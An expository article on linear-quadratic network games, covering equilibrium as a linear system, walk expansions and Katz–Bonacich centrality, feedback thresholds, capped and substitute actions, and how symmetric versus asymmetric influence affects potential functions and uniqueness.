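# Linear-quadratic network games: equilibrium, interventions and the role of symmetric influence

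## What is a linear-quadratic network game?

In a network game, each player's payoff depends on their own action and on the actions of their neighbours in a network. The neighbours may be friends, rival firms or towns on the same river, and the action is usually a quantity, such as hours of study or units of output. In a linear-quadratic network game, the payoff is quadratic in the player's own action and linear in a weighted sum of the neighbours' actions.

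Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) popularized the form in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, an article on peer effects and on which player a planner should remove to change total activity the most. Economists have since applied it to crime, schooling, research by firms and public goods. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, describe it as still the most common payoff in the field. Its appeal is mostly practical, since finding the equilibrium only requires solving a set of linear equations. Most of this work also assumes that influence is symmetric, meaning that player i affects player j exactly as much as j affects i. Many real relationships are far from symmetric, and it isn't obvious in advance which results depend on the assumption.

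### The payoff, term by term

Pupils and their friends make a good first case, and Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou (2009), in *Peer Effects and Social Networks in Education*, took a model of this kind to data on adolescent friendships. Suppose each pupil i chooses an amount of study a_i, and studying pays more when friends study too. The payoff is

u_i = b_i a_i − a_i²/2 + β a_i Σ_j g_ij a_j

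For one of the pupils, Ana, the term b_i a_i is what she gets from studying regardless of what anyone else does. The number b_i is her standalone return, which might be high because she likes the subject. The term −a_i²/2 is her loss from the effort of studying. This loss grows faster the more she studies, because the marginal loss equals the amount she has already done.

The last term captures the influence of her friends. The weight g_ij measures how much pupil j's studying matters to pupil i, and g_ii is zero because no pupil is her own neighbour. The sum Σ_j g_ij a_j is called the neighbour aggregate, and β sets the strength and sign of its effect. Because a_i multiplies the aggregate, her friends' effort changes the benefit she gets from each hour of studying.

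For example, Ana has b_i = 1 and β = 0.5. Her friend Ben studies 2 hours and has weight 1, and her friend Chloe studies 4 hours and has weight 0.5. The neighbour aggregate is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, so each hour Ana studies brings a benefit of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Her marginal cost of studying reaches 3 at 3 hours, so she does best by studying 3 hours.

The general rule comes from differentiating the payoff with respect to a_i and setting the result to zero:

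b_i + β Σ_j g_ij a_j − a_i = 0, so a_i = b_i + β Σ_j g_ij a_j

This is player i's best response. The second derivative is −1, so the solution is a maximum. The response is linear because the derivative of a quadratic is linear. The marginal benefit of an hour doesn't depend on how many hours Ana has already studied, and the marginal cost rises by one with each hour. If Ben studies one hour more, Ana studies half an hour more, whether she started from one hour or ten.

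If r_i is player i's best response, completing the square gives a payoff of r_i²/2 − (a_i − r_i)²/2. A player therefore loses the same amount by going a given distance above the best response as by going that far below it. Ana's payoff is 4.5 at her best response of 3 hours and 4 at either 2 or 4 hours.

That evenness is a separate assumption, because linear best responses do not imply it. In Root and Sadler's counterexample, the payoff is (b_i − a_i)e^(a_i) + e^(a_i) Σ_j g_ij a_j and the best response is b_i − 1 + Σ_j g_ij a_j, which is linear. Yet overshooting the best response by one unit reduces the payoff to zero, while undershooting it by one unit reduces the payoff by only about a quarter.

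Root and Sadler get the linear-quadratic form by adding further conditions on a player's preferences. One neighbour's influence must not depend on what another is doing, and the relative influence of any two neighbours must be fixed, so that an extra hour from Ben always has the same effect as a set number of hours from Chloe. They call another condition midpoint indifference. Suppose Ana's best reply is 3 hours when Ben studies 2 hours, and 4 hours when he studies 4. Then when Ben studies 3 hours, Ana must be indifferent between 3 and 4.

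### Equilibrium and externalities

A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by changing their own action alone. In this game, every player's best-response equation must hold at the same time. Stacking these equations gives a = b + βGa, where a and b are the lists of actions and standalone returns and G = [g_ij] is the interaction matrix. This is the same as Ma = b, where M = I − βG and I is the identity matrix.

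The equations take this form when actions can be any real number, but in most applications they can't. A pupil, for example, cannot study fewer than zero hours or more than twenty-four in a day. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) point out in *Games Played on Networks* that the best response is then the allowed value closest to the unrestricted one. The linear equation no longer holds for a player whose unrestricted best response falls outside the limits.

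When j's action rises by one unit, i's best response changes by β g_ij. If the weights are positive and β is above 0, actions are strategic complements, so i wants to do more when a neighbour does more. If the weights are positive and β is below 0, actions are strategic substitutes, and i wants to do less. Papers on substitutes often write δ for −β, so their positive δ is a negative β here. Ballester and colleagues define both terms "from i's perspective". The qualifier matters because β g_ij and β g_ji can differ, even in sign.

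Neighbours can also change a player's payoff without changing the player's incentives. Suppose Ben plays the drums next door whenever he isn't studying. Ana enjoys the quiet while he studies, whether or not she is studying too, so her payoff gains a term that contains his action a_j but not her own action a_i. That term disappears when we differentiate with respect to a_i, so Ana studies exactly as much as before. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, write such effects as a separate function added to the payoff and call them pure externalities.

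Andrea Galeotti, Benjamin Golub and Sanjeev Goyal leave these terms out of the equilibrium calculation, where they have no effect, and include them when adding up welfare.

We cannot infer from players' incentives alone whether they help or harm one another. Root and Sadler construct two payoff functions that lead to identical choices in every situation, but a player gains from others' higher actions under one and loses under the other.

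### Three economic settings

The pupils' game is the simplest case. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal interpret the same payoff as that of an investment game, in which a neighbour's effort raises the return on one's own. In equilibrium each player's payoff is a_i²/2, as completing the square shows. The 2019 preprint of their *Targeting Interventions in Networks* includes a variant in which players also want to match their neighbours, as managers of different divisions might, so the payoff includes a penalty −(γ/2) Σ_j g_ij (a_j − a_i)². If each player's weights sum to one, the best response is again linear, with the original spillover β̃ replaced by β = (β̃ + γ)/(1 + γ) and every standalone return multiplied by 1/(1 + γ).

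Local public goods work the other way. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal use the example of residents clearing snow. Resident i starts with a level b̃_i of municipal service, adds effort a_i, and gets part of the benefit of the neighbours' shovelling, so that the total is x_i = b̃_i + a_i + β̃ Σ_j g_ij a_j, with β̃ between 0 and 1. The ideal level is τ, and the payoff is −(τ − x_i)²/2 − a_i²/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives τ − x_i = a_i, and solving for a_i gives

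a_i = (τ − b̃_i)/2 − (β̃/2) Σ_j g_ij a_j

This is the standard best response with b_i = (τ − b̃_i)/2 and β = −β̃/2. Neighbours' effort benefits resident i and makes resident i shovel less, so the game combines positive externalities with strategic substitutes. In equilibrium each resident's payoff is −a_i², which has the opposite sign to the payoff in the pupils' case.

The benefit need not be quadratic. In *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014) let each resident's benefit be any increasing, concave function of the total, with a constant cost per unit of effort. Each resident then has a personal target for the total and supplies whatever the neighbours have not, so the response is again linear until it reaches zero.

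Competition between firms is the third setting in Bramoullé and colleagues. Firm i produces a_i units at cost c each, and rivals with similar products push its price down: p_i = p̄ − s(a_i + 2δ Σ_j g_ij a_j), where δ measures how similar the products are. Profit is (p_i − c)a_i. Dividing it by the constant 2s, which changes no firm's choice, gives

a_i (p̄ − c)/(2s) − a_i²/2 − δ a_i Σ_j g_ij a_j

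This is exactly the linear-quadratic payoff, with b_i = (p̄ − c)/(2s) and β = −δ. A rival's extra output lowers both the firm's profit and its best output, so this time substitutes come with negative externalities.

### Who affects whom

The entry g_ij is the weight of j's action in i's payoff, so row i of G shows who affects player i, and column i shows whom player i affects. Parise and Ozdaglar (2021) use the same convention in *Analysis and Interventions in Large Network Games*. Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, call a network undirected if g_ij = g_ji for every pair of players and directed otherwise. Here, "symmetric" means the same as "undirected".

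Two classmates who help each other equally have a symmetric link. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, give everyday cases of links that are not symmetric:

- A city upstream pollutes the water of a city downstream, and nothing travels back. If the upstream city is player 1, g_21 is nonzero and g_12 is zero. This is a one-way link.
- A monopolist and a small buyer both gain from trading, but the monopolist gains more. The two weights have the same sign and different sizes.
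- A criminal gang extorts a small business. The gang does more when the business does well, and the business does less when the gang is active, so the two weights have opposite signs.

Small departures from symmetry are probably the most common kind. *Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of four friends whose weights on one another all lie between 0.90 and 0.99. The first friend's weight on the second is 0.95 and the second's on the first is 0.97, so the network is not quite symmetric.

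Influence can also be asymmetric when a relationship is mutual. Many studies of peer effects assume that people respond to the average of their neighbours' actions. If a pupil's only friend has four friends, the pupil gives that friend a weight of 1 but gets a weight of 1/4 in return. Bramoullé and colleagues treat this as each player having their own sensitivity to neighbours, which amounts to multiplying each row of G by its own number.

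Differences in the cost of effort have the same effect. Suppose two players gain equally from each other's effort, but player 2's cost is a_2² instead of a_2²/2. Dividing player 2's payoff by two restores the standard cost term and halves the weight on player 1, so the rescaled game has weights of 1 and 1/2.

### Eigenvalues of a two-player network

Much of the theory depends on the eigenvalues of G. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers, not all zero, such that multiplying the matrix by the list gives the same list times a constant. The constant is called an eigenvalue. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues.

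For two players, multiplying the actions (x_1, x_2) by G gives the neighbour aggregates (g_12 x_2, g_21 x_1). If (x_1, x_2) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then g_12 x_2 = λx_1 and g_21 x_1 = λx_2. Substituting one equation into the other gives λ² = g_12 g_21, so the eigenvalues are ±√(g_12 g_21).

| Link | g_12 | g_21 | Eigenvalues | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 | 1 | 1 and −1 | 1 |
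| Unequal | 4 | 1 | 2 and −2 | 2 |
| One-way | 0 | 1 | 0 (twice) | 0 |
| Opposite signs | 1 | −1 | i and −i | 1 |

In the symmetric case, if both players act at level 1, each faces an aggregate of 1, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. If one acts at 1 and the other at −1, each faces an aggregate equal to the negative of their own action, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1.

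The one-way link has a spectral radius of zero even though player 1 affects player 2. Eigenvalues depend only on influence that returns to the player it started from, and here none does. With opposite signs, the eigenvalues are imaginary (i is the square root of −1 and has absolute value 1). If β is positive, a rise in player 2's action raises player 1's, which lowers player 2's, which lowers player 1's, and so on.

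Galeotti, Golub and Goyal assume that the spectral radius of βG is below 1. In the symmetric pair, this requires |β| < 1. If both players change their actions by one unit, they then react with a change of size |β|, then one of size β², and so on, so the reactions die out.

### The mutual line and the one-way chain

Two three-player networks show many of the differences that symmetry makes. In both, β = 0.5, every standalone return b_i is 1, and every link has weight 1. In the mutual line, players 1 and 2 affect each other, and so do players 2 and 3. In the one-way chain, player 1 affects player 2, and player 2 affects player 3.

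| Player | Row of G, line | Best response, line | Row of G, chain | Best response, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | a_1 = 1 + 0.5a_2 | 0, 0, 0 | a_1 = 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | a_2 = 1 + 0.5(a_1 + a_3) | 1, 0, 0 | a_2 = 1 + 0.5a_1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | a_3 = 1 + 0.5a_2 | 0, 1, 0 | a_3 = 1 + 0.5a_2 |

The line's eigenvalues are √2, 0 and −√2, so the spectral radius of βG is 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, which is below 1. The eigenvector for √2 is (1, √2, 1), which gives the middle player the largest entry.

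The chain is the line with g_12 and g_23 set to zero, and all of its eigenvalues are zero. Bayer and colleagues call such a network directed acyclic, meaning that every link is one-way and no path of influence leads back to its starting point. Three cities along a river have this structure. Player 1 can choose without knowing anything about the other two, player 2 needs to know only what player 1 does, and player 3 needs to know only what player 2 does. In the line, every player has to work out how the others will respond before choosing an action.

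## What does the equilibrium look like?

In the three-player one-way chain, player 1 chooses 1, so player 2 chooses 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and player 3 chooses 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. In the three-player mutual line, players 1 and 3 both choose 1 + 0.5a_2, so player 2 chooses a_2 = 1 + 0.5(a_1 + a_3) = 1 + a_1. Substituting this into a_1 = 1 + 0.5a_2 gives a_1 = 1.5 + 0.5a_1, so the equilibrium is (3, 4, 3).

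For any other network, multiplying both sides of Ma = b by the inverse of M gives all the actions at once:

a* = M⁻¹b = (I − βG)⁻¹b

This needs only that actions can be any real number and that M has an inverse, which fails only if 1 is an eigenvalue of βG. Bramoullé and Kranton note that the argument holds for directed networks too. For two players the solution is short enough to write out:

a_1 = (b_1 + β g_12 b_2) / (1 − β² g_12 g_21)

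The numerator contains player 1's standalone return and the direct influence of player 2's standalone return. The product g_12 g_21 in the denominator represents influence that goes from player 1 to player 2 and back. If only one player influences the other, this product is zero and the denominator is 1.

### Counting walks

The ordinary series 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + … has a matrix version:

(I − βG)⁻¹ = I + βG + β²G² + β³G³ + …

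Multiplying the sum I + βG + … + β^K G^K by I − βG leaves I − β^(K+1) G^(K+1). The term β^(K+1) G^(K+1) goes to zero as K grows if and only if the spectral radius of βG is below 1.

The identity term I adds each player's standalone return to that player's own action. The term βG adds direct influence, so a unit of b_j adds β g_ij to player i's action. The (i, j) entry of G² is Σ_m g_im g_mj, which sums the influence of j on i through each intermediate player m. In general, the (i, j) entry of G^k sums the weights of all walks of length k from i to j. A walk is a chain of links that may pass through the same player more than once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its links. Ballester and colleagues call these walks "paths", though many writers keep that word for routes without repeats.

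In the mutual line, player 1 has one walk of length 0 (staying put), one of length 1 (to player 2), two of length 2 (to player 2 and then to either end), two of length 3 and four of length 4. With β = 0.5, a walk of length k counts for 0.5^k, so player 1's total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + … = 3. Player 2's total is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + … = 4.

Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, interprets the series as rounds of play. Everyone starts at zero and, in each round, picks the best response to the previous round's actions. Each round adds one more term of the series. In the line, the actions go (1, 1, 1), (1.5, 2, 1.5), (2, 2.5, 2) and so on, converging to (3, 4, 3). In the chain, play reaches (1, 1.5, 1.75) in the third round and stays there, because the chain has no walk longer than two links.

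If β is negative, walks of odd length count negatively. Bramoullé and Kranton compare β = 0.3 and β = −0.3 on a line of five players with standalone returns of 1. With complements, the actions are about (1.66, 2.19, 2.32, 2.19, 1.66), so the middle player does the most. With substitutes, they are about (0.84, 0.55, 0.67, 0.55, 0.84). The end players do the most because they have only one neighbour to rely on. Their neighbours therefore do little, which leads the middle player to do more than those neighbours.

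### Activity and influence

The (i, j) entry of M⁻¹ is the change in player i's equilibrium action when player j's standalone return rises by one unit. These are the entries for the two examples:

| Change in the action of | b_1 rises by 1 | b_2 rises by 1 | b_3 rises by 1 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, player 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Line, player 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Line, player 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
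| Line, column sum | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Chain, player 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain, player 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chain, player 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Chain, column sum | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.25 |

Each row sum is that player's Katz–Bonacich centrality, which adds up the discounted walks by which others affect the player. It is named after Leo Katz, who proposed an index of social status in 1953, and Phillip Bonacich, who proposed a measure of power in 1987. Golub (2018), in *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses*, notes that Wassily Leontief studied very similar measures about thirty years before Bonacich, in work on how industries supply one another.

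A column sum is a player's influence centrality, the sum of the discounted walks by which that player affects everyone, including themselves. It equals the increase in total activity when the player's standalone return rises by one. Golub calls this amount "keyness", but the player with the highest keyness is not necessarily the key player, because removing a player also cuts every walk that passes through them.

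When every standalone return is 1, a player's equilibrium action equals their Katz–Bonacich centrality. In a symmetric network, M and its inverse are symmetric, so each row sum of the inverse, which is a player's action, equals the matching column sum, which is their influence. The most active player in the line is therefore also the most influential. In the chain, the ranking by activity is the reverse of the ranking by influence. Player 3 is the most active, with an action of 1.75, and the least influential, with an influence of 1. A planner who wants to raise total activity by adding one unit to a single player's standalone return should choose player 1, the least active player.

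In symmetric networks, activity also matches influence only when players have equal standalone returns. If player 1 in the line has a return of 5 and the others have 1, the actions are (9, 8, 5). Player 1 is then the most active, but the influence centralities are still (3, 4, 3). Ballester and colleagues handle unequal returns with a weighted centrality, which also weights each walk by the standalone return of the player it leads back to.

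### The theorem of Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou

The 2006 theorem covers a slightly larger game, in which every player also competes with every other player to the same degree. Criminals, for example, may learn from their friends while competing with all other criminals for the same targets. In the notation used here, with a common standalone return b > 0 and weights g_ij between 0 and 1, the payoff is

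u_i = b a_i − (1 + γ)a_i²/2 − γ a_i Σ_{j≠i} a_j + β a_i Σ_j g_ij a_j

The parameter γ ≥ 0 is the strength of the uniform substitutability, and β > 0. Setting γ = 0 gives the standard game.

This form can represent games that mix complements and substitutes. Suppose the pairwise effects in a game range from −0.1 to 0.4. Subtracting a uniform effect of −0.1 leaves effects between 0 and 0.5, which fit a network with β = 0.5 and weights between 0 and 1. Ballester and colleagues use this step to write such a game as uniform competition plus a network of complements.

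Let μ be the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric G. The theorem says that M⁻¹ exists and has no negative entries exactly when βμ < 1. The game then has one Nash equilibrium, everyone's action in it is positive, and

a_i* = b k_i / (1 + γK)

where k_i is player i's Katz–Bonacich centrality and K is the sum of all the centralities.

If A is total activity, the best-response equations become Ma = (b − γA)1, where 1 is a vector of ones. Multiplying by M⁻¹ gives a_i = (b − γA)k_i. Summing over players gives A = (b − γA)K, and solving for A yields the formula. In the line network, K = 10, so with b = 1, setting γ = 0.1 halves every action, from (3, 4, 3) to (1.5, 2, 1.5). Uniform competition lowers all actions in the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change.

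Finally, no equilibrium has inactive players. If some players were inactive, the active ones would choose (b − γA) times their centralities within the active group, so b − γA would have to be positive. But an inactive player's marginal payoff at zero is b − γA plus the contribution of any active neighbours, so that player would gain by acting.

None of this uses g_ij = g_ji. In their third remark, Ballester and colleagues extend the link between equilibrium and centrality to "any asymmetric matrix" of effects. The condition is then written as βρ(G) < 1, where ρ(G) is the spectral radius of G, because an asymmetric matrix can have complex eigenvalues. Golub's 2025 essay states the result for directed, weighted networks from the start.

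So the closed form, the walk expansion and the reading of actions as centralities all survive asymmetry, but activity no longer reveals influence.

### When feedback is too strong

In the mutual line with standalone returns of 1, the equilibrium for a general β is a_1 = a_3 = (1 + β)/(1 − 2β²) and a_2 = (1 + 2β)/(1 − 2β²). The denominator reaches zero at β = 1/√2, or about 0.707, where the spectral radius of βG reaches 1. At β = 0.7 the actions are 85 and 120. At β = 0.8 the formula gives about −6.4 and −9.3, and negative values make no sense for pupils who each want to study more when their friends do.

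If actions cannot be negative, there is no equilibrium at or beyond the threshold β√2 = 1. The weighted total W = a_1 + √2 a_2 + a_3 uses the eigenvector for √2 as its weights. Adding the best-response equations with these weights gives W = 2 + √2 + β√2 W. When β√2 is at least 1, the right-hand side exceeds W for any nonnegative W, so no nonnegative actions satisfy the equations. Each round of best responses raises W by at least as much as the round before.

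In the chain, the equilibrium is (1, 1 + β, 1 + β + β²). It is finite for every β because no influence returns to its source. With β = 2, it is (1, 3, 7).

Adding a weak link through which player 3 affects player 1 creates a cycle. If this link has weight w and β = 2, one trip round the cycle multiplies a change by 2³w = 8w. With w = 0.1, the equilibrium moves from (1, 3, 7) to (8, 17, 35). With w = 0.125, there is no equilibrium.

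Near the threshold, long walks dominate, and it hardly matters which players have high standalone returns. Golub's 2018 note gives the limit for nonnegative networks in which influence can travel from any player to any other. Actions become proportional to the eigenvector p that solves Gp = ρ(G)p, and influence centralities become proportional to the eigenvector q that solves the same equation with G transposed. In a symmetric network, p and q are the same.

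Equilibrium actions and influence centralities can rank players in opposite orders, even when the players influence each other. Consider the two-player network with g_12 = 4 and g_21 = 1, whose spectral radius is 2. With β = 0.49 and standalone returns of 1, the actions of players 1 and 2 are about 74.7 and 37.6, while their influence centralities are about 37.6 and 74.7.

### Complements with a cap

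Real actions have limits, which keep them from growing without bound. If nobody can choose more than L, each player's best response is the smaller of L and b_i + β Σ_j g_ij a_j. An equilibrium then always exists, because the responses are continuous and stay within a bounded range.

The equilibrium is also unique, however strong the feedback. Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan (2014), in *Network games under strategic complementarities*, prove uniqueness for all concave best responses, including the capped linear one, and for some non-concave ones. The linear case has a short proof. Suppose there were two equilibria, a and a′, and some player did less in a′ than in a. Let t be the smallest ratio a′_i/a_i, which is below 1, and let i be the player with that ratio. Everyone does at least t times as much in a′ as in a, so player i's best response in a′ is at least the smaller of L and b_i + tβ Σ_j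 g_ij a_j. Because b_i is positive, this is strictly more than t a_i, which contradicts a′_i = t a_i. The proof does not require g_ij = g_ji, so it also covers asymmetric networks.

The positive standalone returns are essential. Take two pupils with g_12 = g_21 = 1, β = 1 and a cap of 6. If both have a standalone return of 0.01, each wants to do slightly more than the other, and both end up at 6. If both have −0.01, both end up at 0. At exactly zero, any common action between 0 and 6 is an equilibrium. *Equilibria and Systemic Risk in Saturated Networks* (Massai, Como and Fagnani, 2019) shows where such jumps occur in networks with a spectral radius of at most 1, without assuming symmetry. The same equations describe banks that owe one another money, since each bank pays between zero and what it owes. At such a jump, a small loss at a few banks can cause many defaults.

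Caps on actions also change how influence spreads. Bramoullé and Kranton give an example with two groups of four players. Everyone is linked to the rest of their own group, and one member of each group is also linked to one member of the other. With β = 0.25 and standalone returns of 1, the two connecting players choose 6.67 and the others 5.33. With a cap of 6, the connecting players choose 6 and the others 5.

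If the standalone return of one ordinary member rises by 0.1, total activity rises by about 0.53 without the cap, spread over both groups. With the cap, total activity rises by only 0.2, all in that member's group, because the connecting player there was already held back by the cap and does not respond.

The closed form still works for the players below the cap. In *A note on Network Games with strategic complements*, Passacantando and Raciti (2021) show for undirected networks that each capped neighbour j adds β g_ij L to player i's standalone return. In the example, an ordinary member's return becomes 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.5. The three ordinary members of a group each have a centrality of 2 among themselves, so each one's action is 2 × 2.5 = 5.

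Passacantando and Raciti also compute a case with eight players and a cap of 18. Without the cap, four players would exceed 18, one at 20.14 and three at 18.20. With the cap, only the player who was at 20.14 reaches 18. The other three drop to 17.77 because their most active neighbour now does less.

When the feedback is strong, a more central player may not do more than a less central one. Belhaj and colleagues reported this in the 2012 working-paper version. But in undirected networks with equal standalone returns, player i still does no more than player j if all of i's neighbours other than j are also neighbours of j.

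### Substitutes and players at zero

Substitutes need no cap, because nobody wants to do more than their standalone return, but the formula can give negative actions. Bramoullé and colleagues use a star, in which one central player is linked to all the others, who have no other links. With four players, standalone returns of 1 and β = −δ, the formula gives the centre (1 − 3δ)/(1 − 3δ²) and each outer player (1 − δ)/(1 − 3δ²). At δ = 0.3 these are about 0.14 and 0.96. At δ = 0.4 the formula gives the centre about −0.38. Actions cannot be negative here, so the centre chooses 0 and each outer player chooses their standalone return of 1.

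The general rule has two parts. The actions of the active players solve the closed form for the network that remains when the inactive ones are left out:

a_S = (I − βG_S)⁻¹ b_S

where S is the set of active players and G_S contains only the links among them. Every inactive player i must also want to stay at zero, which means that b_i + β Σ_j g_ij a_j is zero or less. Centrality still describes the equilibrium, but only within S. A small rise in the centre's standalone return at δ = 0.4 changes nobody's action, so the centre has no influence at all.

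The 2006 theorem covers only equilibria in which everyone is active, so it stops applying to this star at δ = 1/3, where the centre's action reaches zero. The star still has a unique equilibrium for every δ below 1.

Players can choose zero even when feedback is weak. In the one-way chain with β = −1.5, the spectral radius is zero and the formula gives (1, −0.5, 1.75). Actions cannot be negative, so player 2 chooses 0, and player 3, who responds only to player 2, chooses 1. The active players in a chain are easy to find by working down it. In a network with cycles and strong substitutes, more than one set of players can satisfy both conditions, so the game can have several equilibria.

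## What becomes easier when influence is symmetric?

When influence is symmetric, a network game has a potential function, a single function of all players' actions. When one player alone changes their action, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. An equilibrium is therefore nearly the solution to a single maximization problem, which is usually not true of network games because each player maximizes their own payoff. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory of potential functions in 1996, and Bramoullé and colleagues used it to study games in which some players choose zero and several equilibria may exist.

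### Deriving the potential function

A potential φ must have the same slope in a_i as player i's payoff:

∂φ/∂a_i = b_i − a_i + β Σ_j g_ij a_j

Differentiating this slope with respect to a_j gives β g_ij, and differentiating player j's slope with respect to a_i gives β g_ji. The order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function, so the two must be equal. An exact potential therefore exists only if g_ij = g_ji for every pair of players, although some asymmetric networks become symmetric when each player's action is measured in its own unit.

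A round trip leads to the same condition without calculus. Two players start at 0, and each moves to 1 and back:

| Move | Change in the mover's payoff |
|---|---|
| Player 1 goes from 0 to 1 | b_1 − 1/2 |
| Player 2 goes from 0 to 1 | b_2 − 1/2 + β g_21 |
| Player 1 goes back to 0 | −(b_1 − 1/2 + β g_12) |
| Player 2 goes back to 0 | −(b_2 − 1/2) |

The changes add up to β(g_21 − g_12). Both players end where they started, so φ must return to its starting value and the sum must be zero. With a one-way link of g_21 = 1 and β = 0.5, the movers gain 0.5 in total on every trip, but no function of the actions can rise by 0.5 each time it returns to the same point.

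If G is symmetric, the potential is

φ(a) = b·a − ½ a·(I − βG)a = Σ_i b_i a_i − ½ Σ_i a_i² + (β/2) Σ_i Σ_j g_ij a_i a_j

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up. The double sum runs over every pair twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i), and the factor of one half cancels this. Each link therefore adds β g_ij a_i a_j to φ, which is exactly what it adds to i's payoff and to j's.

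We can still write this formula for an asymmetric network, but its slope in a_i then contains the average of g_ij and g_ji instead of g_ij. For the one-way chain with β = 0.5 and standalone returns of 1, the formula is largest at about (1.43, 1.71, 1.43), which is the equilibrium of a mutual line with links half as strong. The chain's own equilibrium is (1, 1.5, 1.75).

### Why the potential is not total welfare

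When two friends study together, both benefit. Total welfare, the sum of all payoffs, therefore includes β g_ij a_i a_j twice for each link, while the potential φ includes it once. Welfare equals b·a − ½ a·(I − 2βG)a, which is the potential of the same game with β doubled.

On the mutual line with β = 0.25 and standalone returns of 1, the equilibrium maximizes φ at (1.43, 1.71, 1.43), and payoffs total about 3.5. The welfare-maximizing actions solve the same equations with β = 0.5, which gives (3, 4, 3) and a total payoff of 5. Each pupil studies too little in equilibrium because the pupil's own payoff doesn't include the benefit to friends.

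With substitutes, equilibrium actions are too high, rather than too low, to maximize the joint payoff. If two rival firms have β = −0.5 and standalone returns of 1, each produces 0.67 in equilibrium, but their joint profit is highest when each produces 0.5.

The potential also leaves out pure externalities, since they don't affect anyone's choices. Residents who share the benefits of clearing snow and firms that compete for customers have different payoffs, but if their best responses are the same, so are their equilibria. Bramoullé and colleagues therefore use the potential of the quadratic game to find the equilibria of every game with the same best responses.

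### Finding equilibria by maximizing one function

When actions cannot go below zero, maximizing φ is a quadratic programme, meaning a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Its first-order conditions are that the slope of φ in a_i is zero if a_i is positive, and zero or negative if a_i is zero. That slope is player i's marginal payoff, so the conditions hold exactly when everyone is playing a best response, which makes the points that satisfy them the equilibria.

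Bramoullé and colleagues show that the Nash equilibria are the maxima and saddle points of φ over the allowed actions. In an equilibrium nobody can gain by moving alone, so φ cannot rise when only one player moves. If φ can rise when several players move together, the equilibrium is a saddle point.

When all links are substitutes, at least one equilibrium exists. No player wants to do more than they would alone, so we can restrict actions to a bounded region. The potential is continuous, so it has a maximum on that region, and this maximum is an equilibrium.

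Finding every equilibrium is harder. One method tests each possible set of active players, using the closed form and the condition for staying at zero. With four players there are 16 sets to check, and with twenty there are more than a million. No method can be fast in every network, because the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players.

### The lowest eigenvalue

There can be only one equilibrium if φ is strictly concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction. If there were two, the first-order conditions would imply that φ does not initially rise along the straight line from either one to the other. But a strictly concave function that does not initially rise along a line falls all the way along it, so φ would have to be lower at each equilibrium than at the other, which is impossible.

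For substitutes, write δ = −β, so that M = I + δG. If all the actions move along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the curvature of φ in that direction is −(1 + δλ). This is negative for every positive λ, so only negative eigenvalues can cause trouble. G always has at least one of these unless it has no links, because its diagonal entries are zero and its eigenvalues therefore add up to zero. Let λ_min be the lowest. Then φ is strictly concave, and the equilibrium is unique, if

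δ|λ_min| < 1

This is the central result of Bramoullé and colleagues. The standalone returns don't appear in it because they enter φ linearly and so don't affect its curvature. The result also covers symmetric networks that mix complements and substitutes, and games with a cap on actions. With complements only, the same reasoning gives βλ_max < 1, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, which is also the condition for the walk expansion to converge.

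The lowest-eigenvalue condition can be much weaker than requiring the spectral radius of βG to be below 1. Suppose ten firms all compete with one another, with weights of 1 and β = −δ for some δ > 0. The eigenvalues of G are 9 (once) and −1 (nine times). The spectral radius condition requires δ < 1/9, while the lowest-eigenvalue condition requires only δ < 1.

The eigenvalue of 9 corresponds to all ten firms raising output together. Every firm then wants to cut output, which counteracts the change. A second equilibrium needs a change that sustains itself, in which some players do more, their neighbours respond by doing less, and this gives the first group a reason to keep doing more. Negative eigenvalues measure changes of this kind.

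### The four-player line

For four players in a line, with links of weight 1 between neighbours and standalone returns of 1, the eigenvalues of G are about 1.618, 0.618, −0.618 and −1.618. The equilibrium is therefore unique for δ below 1/1.618, about 0.618. All four players are active, and the end players choose 1/(1 + δ − δ²) while the middle players choose (1 − δ)/(1 + δ − δ²).

Above 0.618 this equilibrium still exists, but two more appear. In one of them, player 1 chooses 1, player 2 chooses 0, and players 3 and 4 each choose 1/(1 + δ). The other is its mirror image. Player 2 is willing to do nothing only if the neighbours' actions are large enough:

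δ(1 + 1/(1 + δ)) ≥ 1, which is the same as δ² + δ ≥ 1

This holds from δ = 0.618 upwards, exactly where the eigenvalue condition fails. These are the equilibria at two values of δ:

| δ | Actions | Total activity | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.40, 0.40, 0.80) | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | (0.86, 0.17, 0.17, 0.86) | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | (1, 0, 0.56, 0.56) | 2.11 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | (0.56, 0.56, 0, 1) | 2.11 | 1.06 |

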